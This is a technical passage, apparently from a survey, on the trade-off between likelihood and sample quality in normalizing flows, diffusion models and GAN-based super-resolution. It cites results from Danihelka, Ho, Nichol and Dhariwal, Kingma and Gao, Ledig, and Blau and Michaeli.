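d² / (2s²) + ln s + ½ ln(2π)

to the photograph's negative log-likelihood. With pixel values from 0 to 1, s = 0.001 and d = 0.01, the first term is 50 nats. If s shrinks to 0.0001, it rises to 5,000, while ln s falls by only 2.3. Nobody could see the difference in the samples, because both values of s are well below one brightness level. Danihelka and colleagues suggest that a more powerful critic might be needed to detect it.

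The adversarial flow assigned its own samples an average of −1.12 bits per dimension. The value is negative because the density is concentrated in regions much thinner than one brightness level. The likelihood-trained flow assigned 4.35 bits per dimension to its own samples and 4.27 to validation faces.

Grover and colleagues measured the thinness directly. At 64 random latents, they computed the singular values of the Jacobian of the generator, which maps latents to images. The singular values are the factors by which the generator stretches or shrinks small steps in different directions, and their product is the absolute value of the determinant. On MNIST, the singular values lay in a narrow range after likelihood training but spanned many orders of magnitude after adversarial training. The average log-determinants were −4,170 for likelihood training, −5,184 for the hybrid and −15,588 for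 adversarial training. If the shrinkage were equal in all 784 dimensions, every small step would shrink by a factor of about 200, 740 and 430 million, respectively. The order was the same on CIFAR-10.

The adversarial flow encodes real photographs to latents that don't match the prior. Danihelka and colleagues encoded the validation faces with both flows and measured the standard deviations of two latent coordinates, which would be 1 under the prior. They were 1.06 and 1.03 in the likelihood-trained flow, and 3.95 and 8.96 in the adversarial flow. Both flows reconstruct these faces perfectly. But when Danihelka and colleagues kept half of each latent and redrew the other half from the prior, only the likelihood-trained flow gave images that resembled its ordinary samples.

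Grover and colleagues interpret the Jacobian as a sign of mode collapse, meaning that the generator omits some kinds of image. Their own comparison with annealed importance sampling (AIS) gives some reason to doubt this. AIS estimated 2,916 nats for the adversarial flow, 2,703 for the hybrid and 2,584 for the likelihood-trained flow, the reverse of their ranking by exact likelihood. AIS assumes Gaussian noise, which thickens the thin region, so it mainly tests whether the generator can come close to an image. The exact likelihood also depends on how thin the region is, so a generator could come close to every digit and still have a very low exact likelihood.

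Adversarial training visibly improved samples, especially from small networks. The shallowest Real NVP that Danihelka and colleagues tested produced only locally coherent patches after likelihood training, but more coherent faces after adversarial training. Training it on both objectives also gave more coherent faces than likelihood training alone, and reduced likelihood only slightly.

### A mixture of training images that beats the GAN

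Grover and colleagues compared the adversarial flow with a mixture of Gaussians centred on the training images, which is the lookup table of Theis and colleagues with a larger standard deviation σ. On both datasets, a range of σ values gave the mixture better sample scores than the adversarial flow's best, and a better likelihood than the flow had at its best sample score.

One such value on CIFAR-10 was σ = 0.07, or about 18 brightness levels. Noise of this size is visible, but the mixture's Inception Score was higher than the flow's 5.76. If the closest stored image typically differs from a test image by 30 levels per pixel value, the mixture needs about 7.5 bits per dimension with this much noise, compared with 650 with noise of one level.

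A model that only copies its training images can therefore beat a GAN on both scores, because the Inception Score does not penalise copying and the adversarial flow's likelihood is low enough to beat easily. A good likelihood is harder to reach by copying. Under the same assumption about distances, no choice of σ brings the mixture below about 7 bits per dimension, while the likelihood-trained flow reached 3.54.

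### A hybrid with a more flexible decoder

In *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models*, Lucas, Shmelkov and colleagues (2019) argue that maximum likelihood controls how much probability a model places away from the training images, but not where it places it. An adversarial loss can move that probability towards realistic images. But the two objectives conflict if the decoder assumes independent Gaussian errors in every pixel. Likelihood training then needs a large error variance to cover whatever the latent does not describe, which makes the samples unrealistic and easy for a discriminator to recognise. Adversarial training pushes the variance towards zero and makes the model stop covering difficult images, which likelihood training penalises heavily.

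To solve this, they put a small Real NVP after the decoder. The decoder still assumes independent errors, but in a feature space, and the flow turns them into correlated changes in the image. The flow increased the parameter count by about 1.4 percent, and they made the decoder slightly narrower to compensate. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Bits per dimension | IS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
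| GAN | 7.0 (approximate) | 6.8 | 31.4 |
| VAE | 4.4 | 2.0 | 171.0 |
| VAE with flow | 3.5 | 3.0 | 112.0 |
| Hybrid without flow | 4.4 | 5.1 | 58.6 |
| Hybrid with flow | 3.9 | 7.1 | 28.0 |
| Hybrid with flow, wider generator and better discriminator | 3.8 | 8.2 | 17.2 |
| Hybrid with larger flow | 3.5 | 6.9 | 28.9 |
| Real NVP | 3.5 | 4.5 | 56.8 |
| Glow | 3.4 | 5.5 | 46.8 |

The hybrid with a flow had better samples than the GAN and a better likelihood than the VAE. With a larger flow, it matched Real NVP's likelihood at about half the FID. Some of the trade-off remained, since adding the adversarial loss to the VAE with a flow worsened its likelihood by 0.4 bits per dimension. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, the hybrid had a worse FID than a purely adversarial model (45.5 against 36.6) and a worse likelihood than Real NVP (4.90 against 3.98 bits per dimension).

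The two scores also measure slightly different distributions. Lucas and colleagues generate images by passing the decoder's average output through the flow, without the Gaussian errors that the likelihood includes.

### TarFlow and the effect of noise

Interest in flows declined around 2021 and 2022 because diffusion and transformer models were succeeding, according to the survey *Image Generation Models* (2026). A team at Apple revived it with TarFlow, described in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). TarFlow cuts an image into patches and passes them through eight blocks. In each block, a transformer processes the patches in order and computes a shift and scale for each patch from the patches before it. The order reverses from one block to the next.

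TarFlow reached 2.99 bits per dimension on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, compared with 3.69 for Flow++ and 3.20 for the best earlier model of any kind in the paper's comparison. But when Zhai and colleagues trained TarFlow with the uniform noise that this benchmark uses, they could not get sensible images from it because sampling kept running into numerical problems. They suspect that such narrow noise makes the flow stretch a very thin distribution over a whole Gaussian, which leaves the transformation badly conditioned. Small rounding errors can then grow large enough to ruin the samples, even though the flow is exactly invertible in theory.

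For generation, they trained separate models with Gaussian noise. On a scale from −1 to 1, the best standard deviation was around 0.05, or 6.4 brightness levels, compared with about 0.3 levels for the evenly spread noise. The noise fills in the space between training images, so training covers more of the region that the flow's samples come from.

This choice gives up the record likelihood. The model learns the density of noisy images, which can never exceed the peak density of the Gaussian noise. With a noise standard deviation of 6.4 levels, even a perfect model of the noisy images would need at least 4.0 bits per dimension for any clean image. The model that produces the good samples is therefore not the one that reached 2.99 bits per dimension.

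A flow trained on noisy images also generates noisy images. Zhai and colleagues remove the noise with Tweedie's formula,

x̂ = y + σ² · ∇ log p(y)

where y is the noisy sample and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model is accurate, x̂ is the average of all the clean images that could have produced y. The flow supplies the gradient itself, so this needs no second network. Before denoising, the smallest noise level gave the best FID. After denoising, a moderate level was better.

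TarFlow also uses guidance, which pushes each prediction away from the one the network would make without a class label. In one comparison, this lowered the FID from 25.3 to 5.7. The best TarFlow model reached 2.66, compared with 1.55 for a strong diffusion model. TarFlow's density describes noisy, unguided samples, so it does not apply to these finished images.

With the noise level fixed, likelihood and sample quality improved together. Zhai and colleagues found a strong correlation between training loss and FID, both during training and across networks of different depths. Danihelka and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in Real NVPs trained for likelihood, where the shallowest had the worst likelihood and the deepest had the smallest estimated Wasserstein distance from validation images.

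Architecture also affects sample quality. When Zhai and colleagues replaced TarFlow's patch-by-patch steps with Real NVP-style steps, keeping the transformer, noise and guidance, the FID rose from 5.7 to 20.4. Allowing only shifts, as NICE mostly does, raised it to 51.0. Older flows therefore produced poor samples partly because their steps were restricted, not only because they were trained for likelihood.

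### Denoising in several steps

Choosing the noise level remained a problem, which Chen, Gu and colleagues call the noise dilemma in *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (2026). With little noise, samples have rich texture but poor overall structure, and training can become unstable because the likelihood has no upper limit. With a lot of noise, the structure is good but the denoised images are blurry.

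The blur follows from Tweedie's formula. Suppose a pixel's clean values are Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The formula then moves the noisy value a fraction σ² / (s² + σ²) of the way towards m. When the noise is three times as strong as a texture, this fraction is 90 percent, and the texture keeps about a third of its contrast.

Chen and colleagues trained a single TarFlow on a range of noise levels. The model first generates an image with strong noise, which sets the overall structure, and then removes the noise in small steps, similar to a diffusion model. Five steps were enough for good images, and ten gave the best FID. Training still maximises likelihood at every noise level.

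### Flows on the latents of an autoencoder

*STARFlow* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar flow to the latents of a pretrained autoencoder. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, this gave an FID of 2.40, compared with 4.69 for a pixel-based flow with the same block design. Deeper versions again had better likelihoods and better FIDs.

The latents also needed Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Gu and colleagues tried three ways to handle it. One step of Tweedie's formula gave blurry images and an FID of 2.96, and 30 steps of a separate diffusion model gave 2.53. Retraining the autoencoder's decoder to accept noisy latents was the simplest method and gave the lowest FID, 2.40. The likelihood is a density over noisy latents, so it cannot be compared with bits per dimension for pixels.

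Moving to latents also ends exact reconstruction, because the autoencoder loses detail even though the flow still inverts every latent. When Gu and colleagues encoded real photographs, added the noise and decoded them, the reconstructions had an FID of 2.73, worse than the 2.40 of the generated samples. They conclude that the flow may have reached the limit of what this decoder allows. Guidance may explain how the samples can score better, since it changes which latents the decoder receives.

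Gu and colleagues left open whether the flow and the autoencoder could be trained together, and *MIMFlow* (2026) presents a method for doing so. *SRC-Flow* (2026) reports an FID of 1.65 on the same benchmark, better than the 1.91 of SimFlow, another recent latent flow. Both depend heavily on guidance, without which their FIDs are 8.40 and 10.13, respectively.

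## Diffusion models that gave up likelihood for better samples

TarFlow needed separate models for likelihood and image quality because each required a different amount of training noise. A diffusion model trains on every noise level, from barely detectable to overwhelming. Its loss is a weighted sum of the errors at these levels, and the weights strongly affect whether the model achieves better likelihood or better samples.

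### Adding and removing noise

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that diffusion models can produce high-quality images. Their model, DDPM, adds noise to a training image x₀ in 1,000 small steps, each of which shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds fresh Gaussian noise. One formula gives the noisy image at any step t directly:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

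Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0. With pixel values from −1 to 1, the noise after the first step has a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 1.3 brightness levels. After the last step, the image keeps about 0.6 percent of its original contrast.

Only the reverse direction needs training:

1. Pick a training image and a step t at random.
2. Add noise ε using the formula.
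3. Have the network predict ε from the noisy image and t.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε̂‖², where ε̂ is its prediction.

To generate an image, the sampler starts with pure noise at step 1,000. At each step it subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise, rescales the result and adds a little fresh noise.

A diffusion model is therefore a VAE with 1,000 latents, each as large as the image, and a fixed encoder. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2024) points out that this design avoids the holes that spoil VAE samples. The final latent is almost pure noise for every image, so it closely matches the prior. The mismatch is at most the latent's rate, which in DDPM is about 10⁻⁵ bits per dimension, or 0.03 bits for a whole CIFAR-10 image.

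### The likelihood bound and the simplified loss

DDPM has the same kind of likelihood bound as other VAEs. Each denoising step contributes a KL divergence between two Gaussians, which Ho and colleagues reduced to a noise-prediction error multiplied by a weight:

−log p(x₀) ≤ L₀ + Σ w_t · average of ‖ε − ε̂‖² + constant

w_t = β_t² / ( 2σ_t² α_t (1 − ᾱ_t) )

The sum runs over steps 2 to 1,000. β_t is the variance of the noise added at step t, α_t is 1 − β_t, and σ_t² is the variance of the noise added in the matching generation step. L₀ is the negative log-probability of the image's exact whole-number pixel values given x₁, the least noisy latent.

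If σ_t² equals β_t, the weight is 0.27 at step 2 and 0.0055 at step 500. An error in removing the almost invisible noise at step 2 therefore counts about 50 times as much as an equal error at step 500. The simplified loss sets every weight to 1. Ho and colleagues argued that this focuses training on the harder task of removing strong noise.

They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with each loss. The likelihoods are upper limits on the true bits per dimension.

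| Training loss | FID | IS | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full bound | 13.51 | 7.67 | 3.70 |
| Simplified | 3.17 | 9.46 | 3.75 |

The simplified loss cut the FID by more than three quarters but worsened the bound by only 0.05 bits per dimension, or about 154 bits per image. The FID is 3.17 when measured against the training images and 5.24 against the test images.

Neither likelihood was competitive at the time. Among autoregressive models, the Sparse Transformer had reached 2.80 bits per dimension and Gated PixelCNN 3.03, both much better than DDPM, but Gated PixelCNN's FID was 65.93.

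### Bits spent on invisible detail

Ho and colleagues treated DDPM as a compression method to explain how good samples could come with a mediocre likelihood. In their scheme, a sender and a receiver both have the trained model. The sender transmits the noisiest latent, then each less noisy one down to x₁. Each message uses only enough bits to correct the model's prediction. A final message turns x₁ into the exact original.

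The rate is the length of the messages up to x₁, and the distortion is the length of the final message, L₀. For the DDPM with the best samples, the rate was 1.78 bits per dimension and the distortion 1.97, for a total of 3.75. Before the final message, the receiver's image differs from the original by a root mean squared error of 0.95 brightness levels, or a PSNR of about 48.6 dB. Correcting this error, which is too small to see, takes 53 percent of the code.

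The figure of 1.97 is about what one would expect, because recording a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.95 to the nearest whole number takes about 1.97 bits, whatever the image. Some of the rate also goes to invisible detail. Ho and colleagues plotted the receiver's error against the number of bits received and found that the error fell steeply at first, so the later bits made little visible difference.

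The calculation assumes a procedure that can transmit a random latent using close to the theoretical number of bits. *Lossy Compression with Gaussian Diffusion* (2022) took the idea further with a diffusion model trained for likelihood. The method was expected to work well mainly at high bitrates, but the paper reports surprisingly good performance across a wide range.

That model was based on VDM, which Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Diffusion Models*, designed for likelihood. They showed that with infinitely many steps, the denoising part of the bound becomes

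½ ∫ average of ‖x − x̂(z, v)‖² dv

Here v is the signal-to-noise ratio, z is the noisy image and x̂ is the network's estimate of the clean image. Halving the standard deviation of the noise quadruples v, so low noise levels take up most of the range of the integral.

Suppose a model can predict each pixel value from the rest of the image, except for an independent Gaussian part with a standard deviation of 4 brightness levels. Halving the noise from 16 levels to 8 then reveals about 0.12 bits of information on this part per pixel value. Halving the noise from 2 levels to 1 reveals 0.88 bits, although the change is hardly visible.

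To capture such detail, VDM's network takes sines and cosines of the pixel values as extra inputs, at frequencies high enough to amplify tiny differences. For example, a change of one brightness level shifts sin(128πz) by half a cycle. Kingma and colleagues report large improvements in likelihood from these inputs.

### How much likelihood good samples cost

DDPM's weak likelihood raised the possibility that it was missing parts of the data. Nichol and Dhariwal (2021), in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, investigated this by changing one part of the method at a time. They increased the number of steps to 4,000, which tightens the bound. They also replaced the original linear noise schedule with a cosine schedule that destroys the image more slowly. The linear schedule spent so long on almost pure noise that skipping a fifth of the generation steps barely affected the FID.

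Their network also learned the variances σ_t², which DDPM had fixed. The simplified loss does not depend on these variances, so they used a hybrid loss that added 0.001 times the full bound, and they used that term to train only the variances. They also trained a model on the full bound alone. The gradients of the bound were very noisy, so they sampled steps with large loss terms more often and reduced the weight of each to compensate.

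The table shows bits per dimension and FID for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. The ImageNet FIDs use only 10,000 samples, which makes them higher than they would be with more samples.

| Steps and schedule | Loss | CIFAR-10, bits | CIFAR-10, FID | ImageNet, bits | ImageNet, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, linear | Simplified | 3.73 | 3.29 | 3.99 | 32.5 |
| 4,000, linear | Simplified | 3.37 | 2.90 | 3.77 | 31.3 |
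| 4,000, cosine | Simplified | 3.26 | 3.05 | 3.68 | 27.0 |
| 4,000, cosine | Hybrid | 3.17 | 3.19 | 3.62 | 28.0 |
| 4,000, cosine | Full bound | 2.94 | 11.47 | 3.57 | 56.7 |

Most of the shortfall in DDPM's likelihood could be removed without making its samples worse. Between the first row and the hybrid, CIFAR-10 likelihood improved by 0.56 bits per dimension while the FID stayed close to 3. Training on the full bound gained another 0.23 bits per dimension but made the FID much worse.

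The learned variances improved likelihood without changing the samples much, because the largest and smallest reasonable variances are almost equal except in the last few generation steps. Those steps affect only imperceptible detail but contribute most to the likelihood bound.

Nichol and Dhariwal also compared the hybrid and full-bound models step by step on ImageNet. The full-bound model was better at both ends of the process and the hybrid was better in the middle, so they combined them, using the full-bound network for the 100 steps at each end and the hybrid for the 3,800 between. After longer training, the hybrid had an FID of 19.2 at 3.57 bits per dimension, and the full-bound model had an FID of 40.1 at 3.53. The combination reached 19.9 at 3.52, a better likelihood than either model alone and nearly the hybrid's FID.

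Nichol and Dhariwal also measured recall, which estimates how much of the real distribution the samples cover. A small diffusion model trained with class labels had a recall of 0.72, compared with 0.59 for BigGAN-deep, a GAN of similar size, but the GAN had the better FID, at 4.06 against 6.92. A larger diffusion model beat BigGAN-deep on both measures, with a recall of 0.71 and an FID of 2.92. FID and likelihood both improved as they increased training compute.

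### Weak noise affects likelihood, strong noise affects samples

In *Soft Truncation*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2021) varied the lowest noise level used to train a diffusion model. Training needs some minimum because the loss grows without limit as the noise approaches zero. These are their results on CIFAR-10, with FIDs computed from 10,000 samples.

| Lowest noise level | Bits per dimension | FID |
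|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.95 | 6.95 |
| 0.001 | 3.04 | 7.04 |
| 0.0001 | 2.99 | 8.17 |
| 0.00001 | 2.97 | 8.29 |

Adding weaker noise improved the likelihood and worsened the FID. To find out which stage of sampling made the images worse, Kim and colleagues used each of the networks from the last three rows to remove the strong noise, down to a standard deviation of 1, and then finished every image with the network from the last row. The FIDs were 6.84, 8.04 and 8.29, almost the same as before. Because the final steps were identical, the differences must have come from the removal of strong noise.

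Strong noise hides everything except the overall composition, so mistakes made when noise is strong affect large features. Later steps only refine details. In one example, a generated man had unrealistic curly hair across his forehead. Kim and colleagues concluded that the large loss terms at low noise had left the network poorly trained at high noise.

Their remedy, Soft Truncation, draws a new minimum noise level at random for each batch of training images and ignores all noise below it, so some batches train the network only on stronger noise. The table compares Soft Truncation with fixed weights on CIFAR-10.

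| Training | Bits per dimension | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood weights | 3.03 | 6.70 |
| Weights chosen for sample quality | 3.21 | 3.90 |
| Average weights of Soft Truncation, fixed minimum | 3.06 | 6.11 |
| Soft Truncation | 3.01 | 3.96 |

The last two rows have the same loss on average, but the random minimum gives much better samples and a slightly better likelihood. Part of the trade-off therefore comes from the difficulty of optimising the objective, not from the objective itself. On ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels, Soft Truncation beat both sets of standard weights on both scores. On CelebA, better samples sometimes came with a slightly worse likelihood. One model's FID fell from 4.72 to 1.94 while its likelihood worsened from 2.11 to 2.16 bits per dimension.

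### A likelihood bound for noisy images

Diffusion losses that ignore the likelihood weights may look unrelated to likelihood. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, showed that all the common ones have the form

½ ∫ w(λ) · average of ‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

where λ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. A constant w gives the ordinary likelihood bound. The noise schedule affects how efficiently training estimates this integral, but between its endpoints it does not change the value.

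Their main result applies when w never decreases as the noise gets stronger. The loss is then equivalent to the average of many likelihood bounds, each for images with a certain amount of noise already added. Suppose the weights are 0.2 for weak noise, 0.5 for medium noise and 1 for strong noise. The loss is then the sum of three parts:

- 0.2 times the bound for clean images, which covers all three ranges
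- 0.3 times the bound for slightly noisy images, which covers medium and strong noise
- 0.5 times the bound for very noisy images, which covers only strong noise

The parts add up to the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The model maximises likelihood, but mostly for noisy images, while the benchmark measures it on clean ones. The conflict between likelihood and sample quality is therefore partly a difference in which data the model learns. Kim and colleagues had proved a similar result for their general weights. Unlike TarFlow, a diffusion model receives the noise level as an input, so it can learn from noisy images and still generate clean ones.

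Kingma and Gao's result holds for flow matching, a widely used relative of diffusion training, but not for another popular loss, the simplified loss with the cosine schedule. That loss gives the most weight to images with equal amounts of signal and noise, and less to images with more or less noise than that. Weights that the result does cover can also produce good samples. When Kingma and Gao replaced the loss's weights with ones that never decrease as the noise increases, which the result covers, the FID on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels improved from 1.85 to 1.68 and the Inception Score from 54.1 to 56.8.

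Zheng and colleagues note that the different weightings share the same optimum. A network that predicted the noise as well as possible at every noise level would minimise all of these losses at once. The choice of weights matters because real networks have limited capacity and imperfect training, so they make errors, and the weights affect which noise levels have the larger errors.

### Classifier-free guidance

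Many image generators also change the sampling procedure. Kingma and Gao credit classifier-free guidance to a 2022 paper by Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans. The method trains one network to predict noise both with and without a label c, such as "dog". During sampling, it exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

guided prediction = ε̂(x_t, c) + s · ( ε̂(x_t, c) − ε̂(x_t) )

With s = 0 there is no guidance, and larger values push harder towards the label. The predicted noise is proportional to the gradient of the log-density, with the sign reversed. At each noise level, the guided prediction therefore corresponds to the density

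p(x|c) · p(c|x)^s, up to a constant factor

The extra factor gives more weight to images whose label is obvious. Suppose half the dog photographs are clear portraits, for which p(c|x) is 0.9, and half show a dog partly hidden by furniture, for which it is 0.3. With s = 2, the portraits become nine times as common as the others, because (0.9/0.3)² = 9. This calculation describes the finished samples only approximately, because the guided densities at successive noise levels are not generally noisy versions of a single distribution.

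Guidance therefore raises the Inception Score, even though it reduces variety within a category. The FID can rise or fall, because clearer images can bring the feature averages closer to those of real photographs, while reduced variety changes the covariance. Kingma and Gao's results on ImageNet show both effects.

| Image width in pixels | Guidance | FID, training images | FID, evaluation images | IS |
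|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | No | 1.75 | 2.88 | 171.1 |
| 128 | Yes | 1.78 | 3.16 | 190.5 |
| 256 | No | 2.40 | 3.36 | 225.3 |
| 256 | Yes | 2.12 | 3.69 | 267.7 |
| 512 | No | 2.99 | 4.09 | 232.2 |
| 512 | Yes | 2.65 | 4.43 | 278.1 |

The Inception Score rose at every size. The FID improved at the two larger sizes when measured against the training set, but worsened at all three when measured against the evaluation set. Guidance can help models with worse unguided samples much more. For DiT-XL/2, which runs diffusion on an autoencoder's latents, it lowered the FID at 256 pixels from 9.62 to 2.27 and raised the Inception Score from 121.5 to 278.2.

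Guidance leaves the trained network unchanged, so, as with TarFlow, the measured likelihood does not describe the guided samples.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Breaking the Likelihood-Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* takes up the idea behind Nichol and Dhariwal's combined model. Sampling begins with a network trained for image quality, then switches to one trained for likelihood, which refines the result. The paper reports both strong FID and strong likelihood when the switching point is suitable. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that strong noise matters most for sample quality and weak noise for likelihood.

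Zheng and colleagues aimed only at better samples. Their method, Direct Discriminative Optimization, starts with two copies of a trained model. One stays fixed and generates fake images. The other learns to tell real images from these fakes, using the ratio of the two models' likelihoods as its discriminator:

probability that x is real = σ( β · [ log p(x) − log p_ref(x) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, p is the model in training, p_ref is the fixed copy and β is an adjustable scale. Training raises p on real images and lowers it on fakes, with no separate discriminator network. Diffusion likelihoods take a lot of computation, so the method uses the bound instead. Each round takes less than 1 percent as many epochs as the original training.

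Without guidance, the FID fell from 1.58 to 0.97 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels and from 1.96 to 1.26 at 512 by 512. The method also worked on an autoregressive image model, VAR. After fine-tuning, its FID without guidance was 1.79, better than the original model's 1.92 with guidance, and sampling took half as much computation.

The theory gives no reason to expect the best likelihood from this method. For a suitable balance between real and fake images, Zheng and colleagues prove that the ideal result is proportional to

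p_ref^(1 − 1/β) · p_data^(1/β)

With β = 1, this is the data distribution. With β = 0.5, it is p_data² / p_ref, which overcorrects the original model's mistakes. Where the original model gives an image twice the correct density, the new model gives it half the correct density, before normalization. Like guidance, this moves samples away from regions where the original model placed too much probability.

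The lowest FIDs and the best likelihoods still come from different models. On CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues' fine-tuned model has an FID of 1.30, while VDM, which reaches 2.65 bits per dimension, has an FID of 7.41. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, a diffusion model reaches an FID of 0.97, while the version of TarFlow that reaches 2.99 bits per dimension could not generate sensible images.

Better noise prediction does not reliably lower the FID either. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) combined several diffusion models into ensembles, but this did little to improve measures of image quality. The paper also added errors of different sizes to a model's predictions and found that the FID did not change predictably with the training loss. It attributes the ensembles' weak results to this mismatch between the training objective and the measures used to evaluate diffusion models.

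Likelihood is also a poor guide to the quality of individual samples. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) generated 12,000 images with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet and kept the 10,000 to which the model gave the highest likelihood. The selection strongly favoured simple objects on clean backgrounds, whether or not the images were good. A plain background has little fine texture, so it takes few bits to encode, which means a higher likelihood.

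## Image enlargement, where higher PSNR meant less realistic pictures

Super-resolution means enlarging an image and filling in plausible fine detail. Researchers usually test it by shrinking photographs, enlarging them again with a network and comparing the results with the originals, so each output has a PSNR. People can also judge whether an output looks like a real photograph without seeing the original. Around 2016, the methods with the highest PSNR stopped producing the most realistic images. This led to a theorem about how accurate and how realistic a restored image can be at the same time.

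### Why the most accurate output is blurred

Shrinking a photograph to a quarter of its width and height leaves one pixel for every 16, and many different photographs shrink to the same small image. A network that minimises squared error has to choose a single output c for all of them. Let m be their average, weighted by how probable each one is. Then

average of ‖x − c‖² = average of ‖x − m‖² + ‖m − c‖²

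The first term on the right does not depend on c, so the best choice is c = m, the posterior mean.

Suppose a photograph shows cloth with black (0) and white (1) stripes, each one pixel wide. The small image is flat grey whether the first stripe is black or white. If both are equally likely, the posterior mean is also grey, with a squared error of 0.25 at every pixel. Guessing one of the two patterns gives no error half the time and a squared error of 1 at every pixel the other half, or 0.5 on average. The guess looks like real cloth, but its expected squared error is twice as high, so its PSNR is about 3 dB lower. Gaussian decoders in VAEs blur fine detail for the same reason.

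### SRGAN

In *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network*, Ledig, Theis and colleagues (2016) trained one network in two ways to enlarge photographs fourfold in each direction. SRResNet minimised the squared error. SRGAN started from the trained SRResNet and continued with a loss that combined two terms. The first was the distance between the output and the original in the features of VGG, an image recognition network, and the second was a GAN loss with a weight of 0.001.

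Twenty-six people rated images from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The table shows results on BSD100, a set of 100 photographs. Nearest-neighbour enlargement repeats each pixel, and bicubic enlargement uses a standard interpolation formula. SRCNN and ESPCN are earlier networks trained on squared error.

| Method | PSNR in dB | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 25.02 | 1.11 |
| Bicubic | 25.94 | 1.47 |
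| SRCNN | 26.68 | 1.87 |
| ESPCN | 27.02 | 2.01 |
| SRResNet | 27.58 | 2.29 |
| SRGAN | 25.16 | 3.56 |
| Original photograph | Infinite | 4.46 |

PSNR and ratings rose together from nearest neighbour, which repeats pixels, to SRResNet. SRGAN's average rating was 1.27 points higher than SRResNet's, even though its PSNR was 2.4 dB lower and barely above nearest neighbour's.

Ledig and colleagues also changed the loss in smaller steps. On the 14 photographs in Set14, every change that raised the rating lowered the PSNR.

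| Training loss | PSNR in dB | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 28.49 | 2.98 |
| VGG features from an early layer | 27.19 | 3.15 |
| Squared error and GAN loss | 26.92 | 3.43 |
| VGG features from an early layer and GAN loss | 26.44 | 3.57 |
| VGG features from a late layer and GAN loss (SRGAN) | 26.02 | 3.72 |

Images from the network trained with both squared error and the GAN loss were still rather smooth, which the researchers attribute to competition between the two losses. They could not establish which loss was best on a set of only five photographs. They also warn that invented detail may be unsuitable for medicine and surveillance.

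### The perception–distortion theorem

One possible response was to look for a better measure of error than PSNR. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that no such measure removes the conflict. Let X be an original image and Y a damaged version of it, which may be small, noisy or blurred. A method computes an output X̂ from Y, possibly with the help of random numbers. They define two quantities:

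- Distortion is the average of Δ(X, X̂), where Δ is any measure of the difference between an output and its own original, such as squared error or LPIPS.
- Perceptual quality is d(p_real, p_out), a divergence between the distribution of real images and the distribution of the method's outputs. Lower is better, and it is zero when the distributions are equal.

The definition of perceptual quality corresponds to a common experiment in which people look at one image and decide whether it is real. If half of the images are real, the best possible observer is right with probability

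½ + ½ · TV(p_real, p_out)

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. At a TV of 0.2, the best possible observer is right 60 percent of the time. In practice, researchers often estimate perceptual quality with the FID of the outputs, called rFID for an autoencoder.

The perception–distortion function gives the best perceptual quality that any method can reach with a distortion of at most D:

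P(D) = minimum of d(p_real, p_out) over all methods with average Δ(X, X̂) ≤ D

P(D) cannot rise as D grows, because a looser limit only admits more methods. It is also convex, meaning the curve never lies above a straight line between two of its points. Suppose a coin toss decides, for each image, whether to use the best method for a limit D₁ or the best for a limit D₂. The average distortion is then at most halfway between D₁ and D₂, and the outputs follow an equal mixture of the two output distributions. If d is convex in its second argument, as the KL divergence and total variation are, the mixture's divergence from real images is at most the average of the two methods' divergences. The best method for the halfway limit must do at least as well. The argument uses only the average of Δ, so it works for any distortion measure.

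Convexity means that the first small increase above the minimum distortion improves perceptual quality the most, and each further increase helps less.

A curve that never rises could still be flat at zero, and the most accurate method would then also be perfectly realistic. Blau and Michaeli therefore prove two more results for damage that destroys information. If several methods share the lowest distortion, at least one of them has the wrong output distribution. If only one method has the lowest distortion, its output distribution may be right for a particular problem, but an arbitrarily small change to the problem can make it wrong.

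For example, suppose X is −1 or 1 with equal probability and Y is X plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the more probable value of X given Y minimises the number of wrong answers, and it outputs −1 and 1 equally often, as it should. Now suppose X is 0 in 20 percent of cases and −1 or 1 in 40 percent each. Whatever Y is, either −1 or 1 is more probable than 0, so the method never outputs 0, and its output distribution is wrong even though it avoids averaging.

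### What perfect realism costs

Blau and Michaeli found that perfect perceptual quality requires at most twice the minimum squared error, which lowers PSNR by about 3 dB. Posterior sampling picks its output at random from the originals that could have produced Y, in proportion to their probability given Y. Over all values of Y, the outputs therefore have exactly the distribution of real images. Given Y, the original and the output are independent draws from the same distribution, so they have the same expected squared distance from the posterior mean. The expected squared distance between them is the sum of these two distances, which is twice the posterior mean's own error, the minimum possible.

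The striped cloth requires the full 3 dB loss in PSNR, but other problems require a smaller loss. Let X be drawn from a standard Gaussian, and let Y = X + N, where N is independent noise with a variance of 1. The estimate aY of X has a variance of 2a² and a mean squared error of 1 − 2a + 2a². The last column of the table gives the KL divergence, in nats, from the distribution of X to that of the estimate.

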